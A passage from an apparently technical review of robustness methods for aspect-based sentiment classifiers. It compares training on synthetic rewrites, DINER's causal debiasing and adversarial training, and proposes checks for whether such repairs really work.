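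The MAMS column is the most informative because people, not rules, wrote its mixed-opinion sentences. The synthetic sentences raise BERT's score by 9.12 points on ARTS but by 5.53 on MAMS, so only part of the improvement carries over to natural text. Even the complete system gets only 63.58% of the MAMS items right, compared with 82.52% for BERT trained on MAMS in the same study.

The MAMS-trained BERT also scores a reported 79.38% on ARTS, compared with 75.35% for BERT trained on SemEval and synthetic sentences. Xing and colleagues found instead that training on rule-made rewrites worked much better than training on MAMS. One likely reason is that their training rewrites came from the same rules as the test, while Fei and colleagues used a different procedure. The two studies also score models differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

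Some of the larger gains that Fei and colleagues report need to be confirmed. They list accuracies of 80.73%, 84.46% and 75.18% for MemNet on the three kinds of restaurant rewrite after training on synthetic sentences. Xing and colleagues published exactly these scores for MemNet on the sentences before rewriting. Four of the six corresponding scores for AttLSTM and GCN also match. Seven exact matches are very unlikely to be chance, so the reported gains of more than 50 points on reversals for these older networks may come from a copying error. The BERT results don't show this pattern.

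### Removing shortcuts with a causal model

Another group of methods leaves the training data unchanged and tries to remove the influence of shortcuts from the prediction. DINER, by Wu and colleagues, starts from a diagram of what influences the label. In the diagram, R is the review, A is the aspect, K is the information that comes from reading the two together, L is the label, and C is the context, or what such reviews usually contain.

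- R → K ← A: the model reads the review and the aspect together.
- K → L: this combined reading determines the label, as it should.
- R → L: the review alone suggests a label.
- A → L: the aspect alone suggests a label.
- R ← C → L: the context affects both the review's wording and the label.

The last line is a backdoor path because it links R to L through a common cause. If most restaurant reviews praise several dishes at once, for example, a model can learn to label sentences in that style "positive" without finding the opinion on the target.

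Backdoor adjustment estimates what the label would be if the wording were independent of the context:

P(L | do(R)) = Σ_c P(L | R, c) P(c)

The notation do(R) means the wording is fixed from outside instead of arising from its usual context. The adjustment uses P(c), the frequency of each context among all reviews, whereas an ordinary prediction uses P(c | R), the frequency of each context among reviews with that wording.

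Suppose "cheap" is positive in 90% of sentences that are otherwise praise and in 30% of sentences that are otherwise complaint. In the training data, 90% of the sentences with "cheap" are otherwise praise, so the ordinary estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% positive. If only 60% of all sentences are praise, the adjusted estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. With this adjustment, the model should rely less on the fact that "cheap" usually appears among compliments.

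Real contexts don't fall into such categories, so DINER approximates the categories with vectors from the lower layers of a partly trained model, averaged over the reviews that mention each aspect. It then estimates how much of a review's vector comes from the context and subtracts that part.

The aspect's direct effect needs a different treatment, called counterfactual reasoning. During training, the score for each label is

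ζ_K + tanh(ζ_A) + tanh(ζ_R)

where ζ_K comes from the combined reading, ζ_A from a branch that sees only the aspect, and ζ_R from a branch that sees only the adjusted review. If most training reviews praise the food, the aspect-only branch learns to answer "positive" for "food". At test time, DINER calculates what the aspect would contribute without any review and subtracts it. The remaining score depends less on the fact that food is usually praised.

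SENTA, a 2021 model by Bi and colleagues, also uses backdoor adjustment. Wu and colleagues argue that methods designed for a single input don't suit this task, where the review and the aspect each introduce their own shortcut. They trained DINER only on the original SemEval reviews, so it can't have learned the rules behind the ARTS rewrites, and they report that it outperforms earlier methods on ARTS.

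The diagram has no arrow from the review to the aspect because Wu and colleagues believe that annotators choose the aspect independently of the text. This assumption is doubtful, since the SemEval annotators marked every aspect term in a sentence, so the text largely determined which aspects they marked. The method may still work in practice, but this has to be tested because the causal argument doesn't guarantee it.

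### Testing whether the repair works

Only some of the published tests can show that a repair improved how the model interprets text. A developer who trains on rewrites should first leave one kind of rewrite out of training and test on it. For example, the developer could train the model on RevTgt and RevNon rewrites and test it on AddDiff, then repeat the process until each kind has been left out once.

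Suppose the original model gets 79% of the AddDiff items right, a model trained on all three rules gets 90%, and one trained without AddDiff gets 82%. Training on the other two rules alone therefore gains only three of the eleven points. The other eight may come from learning where AddDiff puts its phrases, or from learning to handle long sentences with mixed opinions. To tell which, the tester can put the added opinions at the start, as in "Music is too heavy and service is severely slow, but great food". A model that has learned to ignore the ends of sentences will do badly on this version.

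Testing on sentences that people wrote is a further check, since Fei and colleagues found a smaller gain on the human-written sentences in MAMS than on the rewritten ones in ARTS. The developer should also train a control model on the same number of extra ordinary reviews, to find out whether the improvement comes from the rewrites or from having more training data. If new reviews are too expensive, repeating the old ones at least controls for the length of training.

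#### A new attack

After repairing a classifier, the tester has to rerun the attack's search on the new model, because the old rewrites target the old model's weak spots and the repaired model may have different ones. An attack that was not used in training is also a useful test. For example, if the classifier was trained on word replacements, the tester can insert misplaced commas or use paraphrases from a language model.

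People should judge whether the successful rewrites from before and after the repair keep the original opinion. When a model becomes harder to fool, the attack has to change more words, as it did in Mamta and Ekbal's experiment, and larger edits are more likely to change the opinion. The attack's success rate in that experiment fell from about 86% to 51%. If judges accepted 80% of the rewrites that fooled the old model but only 65% (an invented figure) of those that fooled the new one, the corrected rates would be 69% and 33%. The success rate would then have fallen by about half, compared with about 41% in the raw figures.

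#### Keeping and changing the answer

Ordinary accuracy should stay about the same, and the developer should check it for each label. A model can keep its overall score while becoming worse at recognising neutral mentions, which are less common than positive ones.

The last check is whether the model still changes its answer when the opinion changes. Training on meaning-preserving rewrites, attack outputs and shifted vectors always rewards an unchanged answer, so too much of it can make a model insensitive to real reversals of opinion.

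Pairs of edits at the same place in a sentence can test whether a repair has just made the model less likely to change its answer. In "boot time is super fast", one version changes "fast" to "quick" and the other changes it to "slow". The model passes only if it answers "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second. Suppose a repair raises accuracy on the "quick" versions from 70% to 90% and lowers it on the "slow" versions from 65% to 45%. The model now changes its answer less often, even when it should, and average accuracy stays at 67.5%. A test with only synonyms would have shown a gain of 20 points.

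The table shows which of these checks the published experiments include. The second column indicates whether training excluded the rules or attack used in the robustness test.

| Repair | New kind of test | Ordinary accuracy after repair | New attack | Separate score for reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMS (Xing and colleagues) | yes | only on MAMS | no | no |
| Rule-made rewrites (Xing and colleagues) | no | no | no | no |
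| Attack outputs (Mamta and Ekbal) | no | yes | yes, the same method | no |
| Shifted word vectors (Karimi and colleagues) | no rewrites tested | yes | no | no |
| Aspect markers (Ma and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no |
| SCAPT (Li and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grammar and synthetic data (Fei and colleagues) | partly, with MAMS | yes | no | yes |

None of these repairs has passed all four checks. Training on rule-made rewrites, which raised ARS the most, has passed none, mainly because Xing and colleagues published only the combined score. Their rules and test set are public, so another group could, without new annotation, retrain BERT with one rule left out and report its accuracy on the originals and on each kind of rewrite.
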